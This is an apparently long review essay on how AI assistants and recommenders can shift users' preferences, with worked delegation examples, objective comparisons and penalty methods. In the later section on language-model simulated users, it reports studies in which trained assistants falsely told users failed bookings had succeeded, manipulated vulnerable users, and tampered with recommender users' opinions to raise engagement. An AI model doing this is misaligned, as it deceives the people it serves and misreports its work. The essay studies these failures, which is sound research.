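- A policy influences the user if her reward functions evolve differently under it than they would if the assistant did nothing. The writer would have stayed a writer, so taking over even one letter is influence.
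- An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user.
- A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. The letters case is ambiguous, because the writer wants the assistant never to write her letters and the delegator wants it always to.

Influence in this sense is close to induced preference shift, measured against the preferences the user would have if the assistant did nothing, though *θ* also includes beliefs and moods. The definition of an incentive is deliberately broad and covers changes that are only a side effect of pursuing the objective, such as those from ordinary retraining.

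"Doing nothing" is harder to define. For an email assistant, it could mean that the user never installed it or that it drafts emails but never sends them, and the same default would have a different measured influence in each case. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows all the user's reward functions and how they change. No developer knows this, but the assumption strengthens their negative result, because the problem of deciding whose wants to serve remains even with perfect information.

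### How far ahead the assistant plans

A natural objective is to rate each step by what the user wants at the time and add up the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks do roughly this, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

In the letters case, the first letter the assistant writes earns −100 because the user is still a writer when rating it. Each later letter earns +100 because the user has become a delegator. The total over *n* letters is 100(*n* − 2), while leaving every letter alone earns 0. Changing the user therefore earns more once the assistant's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, reaches three letters. Over ten letters the gain is 800.

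Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic cases with two reward functions, where one action switches the user from the first to the second and she can't switch back. Let *r*₁ be the best long-run average reward the assistant can earn without the switch, and *r*₂ an average it can earn after the switch. If *r*₂ is greater than *r*₁, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward makes the switch. This is because switching loses at most a fixed amount of reward, *C*, while the advantage grows with each step, for a net gain of roughly *n*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) − *C* after *n* steps. Even if the consultant rated the first letter at −10,000 and each later one at only +1, switching would yield more total reward than not switching after about 10,000 letters.

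The theorem doesn't strictly cover the letters example, because she can go back to writing, but the same calculation applies. The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count in full. If the assistant discounted later rewards steeply, the total gain would be limited and might never make up for a large initial loss.

Adding up ratings from different versions of a person assumes that they share a scale. In another of the paper's examples, again recast as letters, the writer gives 5 to writing a letter herself and 0 to handing it over, while the delegator gives 25 and 20. Over two letters, leaving both to her earns 10 from the writer, while taking over the first and leaving her the second earns 0 from the writer and 25 from the delegator. Because the delegator gives both options higher ratings, an assistant that maximizes real-time reward will take over every letter but the last, even though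 both versions would rather write the letters themselves.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the writer would have rated the first letter far below −100 if she really minded it. But the delegator could then raise her own ratings to match, and the framework has no rule for when this escalation should stop.

Shortening the horizon, a remedy several researchers have proposed, can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust and serves ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In delegation, an assistant with a short horizon might take on letters that it writes badly, because the consultant is glad not to have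 to write them and the complaints come later.

A longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to increase reward, and brings delayed losses into the calculation. These effects can work against each other, and in one constructed example influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it optimal for the assistant to build a compulsive habit in users instead.

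It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict how long a user will stay subscribed after each action, always takes the action with the best prediction, and retrains on the results. Although the assistant chooses one action at a time, Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a standard way of solving the long-horizon problem, so with good enough predictions it converges to the same policy as long-horizon planning. Such predictions are hard to get in practice, and nobody has measured how much that limits the effect.

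### Eight objectives for the letters case

The next table applies the eight objectives to a consultant who starts out as a writer. Carroll and colleagues use "ParetoUD" to mean a rule that every version of the user must do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each step | Takes the letters over, if its horizon is three or more | Rewards making her easier to please |
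| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Takes them over, even with a horizon of one | Any route to her final approval counts as success |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Leaves them alone | Holds her to her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the assistant | Leaves them alone | Gives no credit for helping her change for the better |
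| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but only under policies that don't influence her | Leaves them alone | Often permits very little |
| Myopic reward | The user as she is now, for the next step only | Leaves them alone | Misses delayed costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer picks as correct | Depends on the version | The developer has to know which version is right |
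| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves them alone | Often only inaction passes |

Five of the eight leave the letters alone, which seems right if one sympathizes with the writer. They can go wrong when the starting point or the story changes.

**Initial preferences.** Rating everything by the user's first preferences can still give the assistant a reason to change what she wants. Suppose the consultant has had a secretary for years and is already a delegator when the assistant learns her preferences. It will then write every letter. If she drifts back towards writing, it will take over again to restore the state it first recorded, whatever she now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again from time to time may not fix this, because if the assistant has kept her a delegator, she will answer as one.

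An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant pushes him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because his earlier self would have wanted that.

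A cooking game in which people come to like what they practise shows both problems. One player can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and each time she does a task, her preference moves halfway towards it. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who likes handling onions has more chances to be satisfied. Under real-time reward, a robot partner's best policy is to block the plates until a player who likes delivering soups gives up and comes to like handling onions. Under initial reward, its best policy is to keep her from ever trying an onion, in case she comes to like it. Carroll and colleagues worked these out as thought experiments and did not run them.

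One objective uses the user's final preferences to evaluate everything that came before, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. In the letters case, the assistant writes one letter, the consultant becomes a delegator, and the delegator rates the letter at +100. The −100 that the consultant would have given it as a writer is never counted. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe the objective as carte blanche for influence.

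Chatbot training partly resembles this objective because, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them. An answer can therefore win by persuading or flattering the reader. Carroll and colleagues liken the method to final reward if each word or word fragment is a step, and to myopic reward if each reply is a step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This could reflect a flaw in training on short-term approval, or people may really like to defer, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

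The natural-shifts objective rates each step by the preferences the user would have had at that point without the assistant. Suppose the consultant starts as a delegator. Without the assistant, she would go back to writing her own letters after having to write one. The assistant should therefore write only the first letter, which she would have welcomed as a delegator, and this avoids lock-in. But if the assistant replans after each letter and takes her current state as the new starting point, it writes every letter, because she is still a delegator each time. The baseline has to run from before the assistant arrived, because restarting it at each update builds the assistant's effect on her preferences into the baseline.

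Under natural shifts, the assistant still pushes Derek into poetry if he would have kept his ambition without it. This fixed baseline also gives no credit when a user becomes more patient or more skilled only with help, which is much of the point of a tutor. Carroll and other researchers use the same baseline in a simulated recommender.

A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. ParetoUD picks a policy that is Pareto-optimal within this set, meaning that no other policy in the set scores higher under one of those reward functions without scoring lower under another. In the paper's favourable example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A Taylor who wants to cook and a Taylor who wants to teach would disagree about which career is best, but both would prefer either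 career to staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

Under this rule, the consultant's assistant could correct the spelling in her letters if both versions of her liked that. It could not write any of the letters, because the version of her who writes would object. The rule gives every version a veto, no matter how unlikely that version is or how it might have come about.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider this too conservative because influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome. They would let a system pursue the user's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as the consultant's wish to finish early and her sense of herself as someone who writes to clients personally. The system measures this conflict at each step and must keep the sum over time below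 a tolerance. Another limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that the user's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end, also stay below a tolerance.

The endorsement test alone would let the assistant take over the consultant's letters, because the consultant is content. Final reward has the same weakness, so the other limits would have to protect the consultant. Someone also has to set the tolerances by deciding how much change is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the system's actions from the design of the interaction, which people set. A delegation default is part of the design, so the developer is responsible for it even if a model chooses each action.

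### Does later approval make a change legitimate?

The ratings in the letters case would still be −100 and +100 if the consultant rewrote every letter six times, worked past midnight, hated the idea of delegating the letters, and was relieved once she had. But many people would then side with the delegator. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI personal trainer. Diana, tired on the couch, doesn't want to be told to exercise, but she is glad of it once she has more energy. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any rule based only on that structure will treat the two alike. Treating them differently requires a view about which preference changes are legitimate.

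One view, drawn from work on nudges, is that people's own later judgment should decide whether a nudge made them better off. Nudges are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case for this test. In the first, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them act on them. In the second, they struggle with self-control. In the third, they would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way.

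The consultant's letters are a small example of the third kind. If the assistant takes them over and she approves, her approval is partly a result of the takeover, and she would also have approved if it hadn't taken them over. Her approval still has some value, since regret would have been a warning, but it can't justify the default by itself.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, raises this objection and looks for a better test. As Carroll and colleagues describe the test, people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one moment from her overall judgment, which also gives some weight to her values at other times. For a single letter, if the writer gave a weight *w* to the delegator's rating, her overall judgment would be −100(1 − *w*) + 100*w*. This is positive when *w* is above one half, so she could then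 accept a change that she currently dislikes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to choose the weights, and point out that changing them at each decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

A consultant who says today that she wants her letters written for her is an adult making a decision about her own work. Overruling her on behalf of her January self would be paternalistic, and that earlier self has no obvious claim to be the real one. But people sometimes ask others to hold them to an earlier decision. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife's consent can undo it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he later loses his ideals and asks. Carroll and colleagues give a modern version in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it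 to order some. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction can't honor this kind of earlier request.

**Suspicion of adapted preferences.** People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster analysed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the consultant's writing has deteriorated and she now says that personal letters were never worth the trouble, she may have adapted her preferences in this way. This worry is strongest if the assistant caused the decline, and weaker if she could easily start writing again but doesn't want to.

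Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If defaults work similarly, they will most easily change what users want where users had few settled preferences to protect. A change in how a user wants her scheduling replies written would then be less troubling than a change in how she wants to write letters she cares about.

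Later regret isn't decisive either. Derek regrets becoming a poet, but the ambition was his own, and an assistant that had talked him out of it would also have changed him. Parfit argued that every judgment about a life is made at a particular time, so there is no neutral moment from which to settle such cases. Asking the consultant at the start, at the end, or both gives evidence about the change, but none of these is conclusive.

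Another approach is to judge a preference change by how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that human values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A plausible test is whether the person knew about the change, took part in it and could have stopped it. The switch to sending the consultant's scheduling replies does poorly on this test because she learned of it only afterwards. If she had deliberately tried out delegation for a month, with an easy way back, the same final preference would be much harder to criticize. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework can't directly express a person's wishes about how their preferences should change.

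**Learning to trust a good tool.** Users sometimes delegate more without any change in their values, because they have learned that the tool is reliable. After the assistant writes 50 good letters, the consultant's rating of delegation may go from negative to positive because her beliefs about the assistant have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count this as a change in her reward function, but they warn that methods for learning rewards tend to mix beliefs with preferences. One remedy they discuss is to rate each action as the user would if her beliefs were correct.

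The best defence of rising delegation is that users learn how accurate the assistant is. Suppose a writer wrote her own letters in January and later handed them over to an assistant. If she would have done so in January had she known its true error rate, her later choice is ordinary learning, and a default that anticipated it saved her some time. The defence fails if she trusts the assistant because she stopped checking the letters. It also doesn't apply if she liked writing them for its own sake, because information about quality gives her no reason to stop.

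*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concerns people whose moral judgments shift between sessions, where it is also difficult to infer motives from a record of choices. Some later choices reflect better-formed preferences and some reflect less thought, so a developer has to understand what caused a change before deciding whether the system should follow it.

### Serving current wants while they move

Developers could set these disputes aside and build assistants that do what users want now. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalization already targets the user's currently inferred preferences, and so fails to account for changes in the user. An assistant that faithfully followed current preferences, without lying or planning to change anyone, would avoid the worst results of long-horizon optimization, but it could still greatly change what the user wants.

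Suppose the writer rates a full letter by the assistant at −100, a rough draft from it at +5, and no help at 0. The assistant considers only the next letter, so it offers a draft. After some months of editing drafts, she has become an editor, who still rates drafts at +5 but now rates full letters at +10, so the assistant writes full letters. At every step it chose the option she rated highest at the time, and it never counted the benefit of changing her preferences, yet it ended up doing something she had originally rated at −100.

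Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to function. If AI replaces that labour and thought, these systems no longer need people, and people become less able to steer them. The paper concludes that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its local instructions require, so aligning individual systems is not enough.

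Three of their mechanisms apply directly to delegation. Competition puts pressure on firms that keep humans closely involved, so the consultant may lose clients if her rivals' assistants answer within minutes. People also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, so deskilling can begin before anyone delegates. Finally, culture shapes preferences as well as expressing them. If assistants write most letters, a handwritten style may come to seem slow or odd, and the consultant may lose her taste for it even if her own assistant did nothing to change it. An assistant that tracks her current wants would follow all of these changes and could not distinguish them from changes she made for her own reasons.

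Induced preference shift can weaken consumer choice, which Kulveit and colleagues list as a means of deliberate control. Being able to switch assistants protects users well when an assistant's defaults annoy them. It protects them less when they have grown used to those defaults, because they would then choose a replacement that works the same way.

The larger argument is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the account of mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. Kulveit and colleagues' case is also mostly conceptual, and the step from many small delegations to a permanent loss of human influence depends on competition and politics as well as on assistants. The narrower point about one user doesn't depend on that step. In the example with drafts, an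 assistant no better than today's would be enough to change what the user wants.

The narrower point also does not show that the consultant is worse off. If she moved from drafts to full letters because the letters were good, then serving her current wants faithfully worked well at every stage. Kulveit and colleagues note that even if culture largely determines what people want, one can still study how different cultural patterns affect their welfare. For a single user, such a study would consider her income, her free time, her clients and what she can still do without help, as well as her stated wants.

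Kulveit and colleagues also observe that many social systems lack an external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Researchers studying delegation can still use people who have never had such an assistant as a reference point. But that group shrinks as assistants spread, and what its members want will also change if their clients and colleagues come to expect them to work as fast as people who delegate.

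## Simulations that estimate and penalize preference shifts

People who have never had an assistant make a good reference point, but a developer may not be able to find enough of them. With a good enough model of users, the developer could instead simulate the same person under a predicted default, a random default and no default, then compare what that person wants at the end of each run. Researchers have developed this approach in most detail for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees. They first asked whether such a system would learn to change its users without being told to.

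### Simulated systems that learn to change their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a system causes in its own input data. A system has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learning method doesn't lead the system to pursue it, and Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training method can reveal it.

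One of Krueger and colleagues' tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point on the current turn and raises it by a full point on the next, so constant cooperation averages 0 per turn and constant defection −0.5. The program was trained to maximize only the current turn's reward, which should lead it to defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated on the previous turn tended to have higher scores at selection time. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection.

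They also simulated a news recommender. The simulation was built so that showing an article raised users' interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving each recommender between separate copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but worked poorly for news.

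A company that compares several assistants and keeps the one that scores best is selecting in a similar way. Changes in the mix of users also matter for delegation. If people who dislike automatic replies stop using the assistant, it will handle a larger share of replies even though nobody's preferences have changed. To distinguish this from induced preference shift, a developer has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

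*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions in order to increase later engagement. The test for it compares the policy a system has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want afterwards. If the two policies differ, the system is exploiting its influence. The test needs a simulation because researchers can switch the influence off only there.

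Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on research into polarization, they assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side. A recommender trained by Q-learning on five simulated users developed a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to the user, who had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on the centrist.

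A much cruder policy earned about as much reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the best record so far. Tampering therefore gained the recommender little, yet repeated training kept producing it. A developer can't assume that a system won't tamper with its users just because tampering barely increases its reward.

Users' preferences can also drift when the recommender only follows its estimates of what they like. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) assumes that people come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suit them, and slightly less if they don't. Under this assumption, preferences never settle, and the probability that a user likes an item moves towards 1 or 0. Randomness in the recommendations weakens the effect. On a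 real video service, showing less borderline nudity to people who had seen a lot of it raised their overall engagement by 2%, so interrupting the loop need not reduce engagement. It is unclear from this result whether their preferences changed.

The researchers built the users' susceptibility into each of these simulations, so the results show what learning systems do when users can be changed in a particular way but don't measure how easily real people change.

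### Estimating what a new policy would do to users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect such shifts before a recommender reaches users. Their method uses records a company would already have, namely the slates (the sets of items shown) and the item each user picked, to estimate how preferences change.

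Those records don't contain preferences, so the method needs a choice model, a formula for how preferences produce choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences *u* and an item *x* as lists of numbers, and the item's value to the user is their dot product, *x*·*u*. The probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by *e*<sup>*β*(*x*·*u*)</sup>. A higher *β* makes choices less random. Suppose a user values item A at 1 and item B at 0, and *β* is 1. If the slate is half A and half B, she picks A 73% of the time. If only a tenth of it is A, she picks A 23% of the time. A record full of B can therefore come from someone who prefers A, and the method can infer this preference because it accounts for what she was offered.

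The procedure has four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates her preferences at the next step. The choice model turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked.
2. To test a new policy, the developer lets it produce a slate, draws a simulated choice from the network, adds both to the user's history, and repeats. Many such runs show where the policy would take her preferences.
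3. The developer compares the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the developer has some reason to trust. One comparison is with no change at all from her initial preferences. The other is with her "natural" shift, which Carroll and colleagues approximate by simulating her with a recommender that shows items at random.
4. The developer trains the final policy in the simulator, with both comparisons in the objective.

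The third step is harder for existing users, because earlier recommendations have already influenced them. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under the random recommender. The third network's estimates were somewhat worse than the others' in tests, since it has to predict a history that nobody observed.

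Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the item a user picks at step *t* under the new policy and *u<sub>t</sub>* her preferences at that time. Her initial preferences are *u*₀, and *n<sub>t</sub>* stands for the preferences she would have had by then with the random recommender. The penalized objective is to maximize the expected total, over all steps, of

*x<sub>t</sub>*·*u<sub>t</sub>* + *ν*₁(*x<sub>t</sub>*·*u*₀) + *ν*₂(*x<sub>t</sub>*·*n<sub>t</sub>*).

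The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two are the same item's value under the preferences she started with and under those she would have developed naturally, weighted by *ν*₁ and *ν*₂. Adding these terms is equivalent to penalizing distance from those two sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between two sets of preferences as the difference in the chosen items' value under each. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives all three terms equal weight, which is the version they tested.

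### What the penalty achieved

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also simulated the "real" users, whose preferences they could then look up. They gave the learned model only slates and choices, from 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and used 7,500 of those histories for training.

Preferences and items in this simulation are directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer it is to their preference. Users start with preferences around 130°. They expect future slates to resemble the current one, and they move towards preferences that such slates would satisfy. The simulation has two built-in attractors, at 80° and 270°, where users choose less randomly and so bring in more engagement. The attractor at 270° is stronger. Most users drift to 80° when recommendations are random, whereas a recommender trained for long-run engagement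 drives them to 270°.

The next table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated users, using their true preferences. A myopic policy maximizes only the current step.

| Policy | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
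| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on the learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalized, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training gets the highest engagement by leading users to items that their earlier selves would, on balance, have disliked. The myopic policy shifts users in the same direction, but less. The penalty reverses this effect but reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree. Compared with the unpenalized myopic policy, engagement is only about 8% lower.

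The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked, because the sum adds up the three scores that the penalized policy was trained to maximize. It means users are better off only if the two comparisons are good ones. The penalized myopic policy even has higher engagement than the unpenalized one, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, since it ignores how each step affects later ones.

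The distance measure can also be negative. Under the penalized long-horizon policy, items score 6.21 by users' initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones. The measure captures only how differently the old and new preferences value the items a user picked, not how far her preferences have moved. If an assistant handled only the consultant's scheduling while her attitude to writing letters changed completely, the measure could miss that change.

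The last two rows are closer to a developer's real situation, in which nobody knows how preferences change. A penalized policy trained entirely on the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the true users, which is the most encouraging result in the paper. But the developer would also have to use the learned model for evaluation, and it badly understated the harm from the unpenalized policy trained on it, giving that policy a score of 1.48 by natural preferences when the true score was −1.83. It still correctly ranked both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones, although it put the two penalized policies in the wrong order.

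The simulated data also made prediction easier, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed a uniform mix of items 80% of the time. This is close to the random recommender whose effects the model had to predict. Most companies' records contain much less of this kind of variation.

### Penalties and caps

A penalty can fail to prevent a preference shift if the shift produces enough reward. In the letters case, taking over ten letters scores 800 by the consultant's ratings at the time, but −1,000 by her initial preferences. It also scores −1,000 by her natural preferences, because she would have stayed a writer without the assistant. With equal weights the total is −1,200, so the assistant leaves the letters alone. But if she rated each letter at +300 instead of +100 after becoming a delegator, the assistant would take over if it planned five or more letters ahead. The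 right weights therefore depend on how strongly the changed user will approve, which the developer would have to know beforehand.

Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on preference shift that no amount of reward can outweigh. They measure the gap between a user's expected preferences under a policy and under a baseline policy. The sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget, and the gap at each step must stay below a maximum. In the earlier example with memory, the rate at which the consultant would delegate with the default off rises from 30% to 48% in five periods. Against a baseline of 30%, the gaps add up to about 51 percentage points, so a budget of 30 points would rule out the default before the end of the fourth period.

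The second limit is meant to slow the change, but as written it restricts the size of the gap rather than how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Averaging the gap across all users could also hide a shift, because a system that pushed half of them towards delegation and half away from it could stay within the limit. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation similarly polarized users in opposite directions.

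Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. An email system could similarly be compared with a human secretary, who would also have taken over some of the consultant's letters. That baseline would permit far more change than one in which the consultant has no help.

### Applying the method to delegation defaults

Most parts of the method have a counterpart in delegation:

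| Recommender system | Delegation default |
|---|---|
| Slate | The settings available for a task, and which of them is preset |
| Choice | Keeping the preset, changing it, or editing or undoing the result |
| Engagement | How well the way the task gets done fits what the user wants |
| Initial preferences | What the user wanted before the default, preferably from asking her |
| Random recommender | A preset drawn at random for each task |

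A developer could then train an assistant on simulated users and add the two comparisons to its objective. The developer could also apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test by training a second assistant on simulated users whose preferences never change and looking for tasks on which the two assistants choose different defaults.

The random baseline works less well for assistants. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but an assistant with random defaults still does a good part of the user's work. Suppose it presets delegation for half of the consultant's replies, and her underlying rate drifts as in the earlier example. After five periods, she would delegate 42.5% of replies with the default off, compared with 48% under the predicted default. The measured shift would be about 6 percentage points, although the shift relative to no default is 18.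 Random defaults would also send some messages that nobody should send without asking. An assistant that always leaves the task to the user is a better baseline for dependence and deskilling, but a developer whose records cover only people with an assistant has little evidence of how users would develop without that help.

### When the user makes no choice

The biggest obstacle is the choice model. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption about how people choose is almost unavoidable, because a record of choices alone isn't enough to infer both what people want and how their wants turn into choices. Their model is a reasonable approximation for someone who looks at a feed and clicks on something, but a user who leaves a default in place may not have looked at the options at all.

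Carroll and colleagues require their simulated users to pick an item from every slate. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding a "none of these" option. That would work for a feed, where ignoring every item has no further effect. In delegation, however, the assistant carries out a default that the user ignores, and the record is the same as if the user had approved it.

The earlier calculation about unopposed replies shows how much depends on this. With *w*, the share of replies the consultant wants handled, at 0.5 and *q*, her chance of objecting to an unwanted one, at 0.2, 90% of replies went through unopposed. A later rise to 95% could mean that her attention has halved, lowering *q* to 0.1, or that her attention is the same and *w* has risen to 0.75. If the cause was habituation alone, a model that assumes constant attention would still produce an estimate of a large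 preference shift. A model that assumes she checks every reply would wrongly set the baseline *w* at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues tested a moderately wrong choice model, and their preference estimates were still good. They also found that a wrong model predicted choices less accurately, which a developer could use as a warning. The warning wouldn't help here, because both explanations predict the same 95%. They note that different preferences can imply exactly the same choices, but in their simulation, the way the network represents preferences was enough to lead it to good estimates.

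A developer could penalize changes in behaviour instead of changes in estimated preferences, for example any rise in delegation above the baseline. This removes the need for the choice model, but it would also penalize an assistant for being reliable, because users delegate more when they learn that it does good work.

Better data would help more than a better formula. The assistant could record whether the user opened a reply before it went out and how long she looked at it. For a small random share of tasks, it could present the options with nothing preset, so that she has to choose. The developer could use these choices to estimate *w* independently of *q*, then compare them with her behaviour under the default to estimate *q*. Even then, people can choose without much thought, as participants in Yan's permission study may have done when they approved most of the agent's overreaching actions.

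### Language models as simulated users

Newer simulators seem to avoid the need for the choice model. A researcher describes a person to a language model, shows it a default, and asks what the person would do. The simulator then uses that answer instead of the choice model's formula.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models as simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and repeatedly trained an assistant on those ratings. In one setting, the user delegates a booking, such as a flight, to the assistant, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Because users rated error reports poorly, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users were open to harmful encouragement.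 The assistant learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character, and treated the others properly.

Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no clear deterioration. Williams and colleagues don't claim that typical users would give such ratings. Their results also concern approval, which a system can win without changing what anyone wants. But any assistant whose work is hidden from its user gives that user the same incomplete view as the booking tool did.

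Researchers also use simulated users to raise engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents a recommender trained on a learned model of users. When the researchers changed a user's past ratings from five stars to one, the simulated response to the same item changed accordingly. Their recommender earned the highest total reward of those compared over ten turns, but the simulator assigned that reward. The researchers call the simulator a useful proxy and not an oracle, which is sensible given how far Carroll and colleagues' learned model overrated the policy trained on it.

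There is little evidence so far that language models can stand in for people making decisions about delegation. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with people in an earlier experiment who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. When the AI hedged heavily on a college mathematics question, people relied on it 15% of the time. One model playing the user relied on it 83% of the time, and three others never did.

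The most accurate stand-in was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best, so stronger models may do better, though the largest model they tested was less accurate than a smaller one.

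Other comparisons also find differences between simulated users and real people. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimate how often agents succeed with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately hard ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) examines a known paradox in which people disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it. Some simulated users disclosed less when given that control. A developer relying on them might expect a new permission setting to make people more cautious when it would lead them to disclose more. According to the paper, simulations are believable enough for finding possible problems but not accurate enough for estimating how many people will adopt something.

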